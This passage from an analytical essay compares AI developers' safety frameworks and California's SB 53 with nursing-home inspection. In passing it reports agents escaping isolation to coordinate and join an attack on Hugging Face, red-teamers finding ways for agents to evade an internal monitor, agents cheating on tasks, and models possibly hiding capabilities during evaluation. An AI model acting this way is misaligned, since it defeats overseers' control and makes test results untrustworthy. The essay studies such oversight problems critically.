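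The closest thing to disengagement among developers is failing to publish a promised framework. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. But companies may fail to publish for other reasons, such as a change of business or a shortage of staff. Mistral also signed the EU Code, which requires it to give a framework to the AI Office but not to the public, so it had hardly withdrawn from regulation.

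The reason for a late report is just as unclear. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model report, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing its evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report the following month. The model's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds in the draft framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework no longer contained those thresholds. The delay could have been game-playing, or the staff may have been rushing to release a product and left the paperwork until later.

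### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute about a framework's wording concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53.

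OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. It also concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, relying on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts because it had no definitive test.

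Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

If the critics are right, this closely resembles the game-player whose lawyer has discovered that the rule requires less than it seems to. The timing counts against OpenAI, which published its interpretation together with the model it was needed for. But people often notice that a rule is unclear only when an unforeseen case comes up. Earlier internal messages would help settle the matter. If they showed that staff had assumed high cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards, the clarification would look like an excuse.

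A nursing home could also dispute the meaning of a standard, but an inspector decided whether the home had complied. OpenAI wrote its own rule, interpreted it and judged its own model against it. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can challenge that judgement in court, but the company faces no penalty for a misleading statement about compliance if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

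### Looking for a marked knot

The invisible-ink test of restraints worked because researchers marked the knots themselves, staff could not see the marks, and a mark moved only if someone untied the resident. An audit of an AI developer may have none of these features. Anthropic, for example, promised roughly annual outside reviews in the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working within that limit can confirm that staff completed a risk assessment without checking whether it was right, much as an inspector might confirm that a turning chart had no gaps without checking whether staff had turned the resident.

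Other organisations' records offer a better check, as hospital claims did for falls. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. METR, an independent evaluator, then found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

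The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outside records could help to show whether a count like this is complete. Suppose a developer lists 80 incidents, and other companies independently discover ten, of which six are on the list:

share of incidents on the list = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

estimated total = 80 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 133

With only ten outside cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from under 100 to more than 250. The calculation also assumes that outsiders are equally likely to notice listed and unlisted incidents, which is doubtful because an incident confined to the developer's own computers leaves no trace elsewhere.

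Trying to defeat a safeguard tests it more directly than reading a document about it. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

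This check led to a change that reading a framework could not have prompted. But OpenAI had agreed to the test and knew when it would take place, so it resembled an announced inspection. Staff in the restraint study returned to their earlier practices within weeks of the programme's end, so an outside team would have to come back, preferably without warning, to find out whether the monitoring had lasted.

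Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's cooperation. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The table lists some of its results beside the scores that the developers' frameworks had received.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Developer's framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 33% |
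| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 20% |

The two developers whose frameworks scored highest also had the models that cheated least. Careful companies may both write better frameworks and build models that cheat less, but four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the scores are for older versions of the frameworks. The two Google models are more informative because one cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. A customer can therefore learn little about a particular model from what its developer has promised.

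Cheating on a task is also very different from causing a catastrophe. A low cheating rate in a developer's own report would not necessarily contradict a high rate in the tracker, because SB 53 lets developers choose their tests and the two figures may come from quite different tasks. For a fair comparison, the developer and the outsider would have to run the same scenarios separately, as the Australian inspectors and the researchers' nurse did when they rated the same homes.

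AI testing also has a difficulty that nursing-home inspectors never faced. Staff could tidy up when they saw the inspectors arrive, but a resident's pressure sore looked the same whether or not an inspector was there. Stelling and colleagues note that an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities during an evaluation. Its developer could then publish misleading test results without being dishonest.

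### Broad principles without inspectors

Australia's 31 broad standards produced much closer agreement between inspectors than America's thousand detailed rules. This does not necessarily mean that AI laws should also state broad principles. SB 53 largely does so, naming ten matters that a framework must address and leaving the content to the developer.

The Australian inspectors visited nursing homes, talked to residents and discussed every standard as a team, so they could use vaguely worded standards to judge whether residents were well cared for. No inspectors visit AI developers under California's SB 53, so its vague wording leaves developers room to judge themselves. The nursing-home evidence therefore supports broad principles for AI only if a regulator also has inspectors with the access and skill to apply them.

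More detailed rules would remove some of this room for interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and how often companies test their models. A model that triggers special safeguards at one company might not at another. Common definitions would make the reports easier to compare, and one clearer sentence might have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

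But each clarification can create new disputes, and AI models change faster than nursing homes. A rule that listed particular tests could soon reward developers for passing tests that no longer measured the danger. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) goes further and suggests that growing regulation can make organisations look better governed while they lose control of their AI systems, but offers no data to test the idea.

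Braithwaite and colleagues would reserve set protocols for faults that are unusually hard to measure. Dangerous capabilities probably qualify, because inspectors can't observe them by touring a developer's offices. A regulator could prescribe common tests for a few of these capabilities and use broad standards for other matters, such as whether a company responds adequately to warning signs. It could then have two teams assess the same developer separately and calculate how much more often they agreed than chance would predict. Two of the auditors hired under the White House accord could try this first by assessing one company without conferring.

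### How far the comparison can go

The Australian researchers identified postures by asking directors of nursing what they thought of regulators. No comparable survey of staff at the leading AI developers appears to have been published. The Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a catastrophic loss of control, but people who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues, and their fear of AI doesn't show what they think of regulators. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from whistleblowers, who may not be typical either.

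An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they think a framework serves its purpose, whether they trust the officials who might enforce it, and whether they would report a breach. It would need to include engineers and managers as well as the lawyers and policy staff who deal with regulators. In a nursing home with about 40 employees, the director of nursing usually had the final say, but a large developer has no equivalent person. The people who write its framework may be committed to it, while those who release its models may never have read it.

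Even a good survey could not repeat the Australian analysis with so few companies. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation between a posture and compliance has to be about 0.1 among 410 homes, but about 0.58 among 12 developers. Researchers could survey many employees at each company, but they would learn more about the employees than about why one company complied better than another.

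The outcomes are also much harder to observe. Pressure sores are common enough to compare between homes, at least roughly, but the catastrophes that SB 53 describes are rare or have never happened. Suppose researchers followed 12 developers for three years and saw no catastrophe. If each developer had the same independent risk every year, that record would still be compatible with an annual risk of about 8 per cent per developer, because:

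(1 − 0.08)^36 ≈ 0.05

Lesser incidents, such as agents escaping from tests or switching off monitoring, happen often enough to be counted. They are a more useful measure for now, although a developer that searches thoroughly will find more of them and may appear less safe than one that barely searches.
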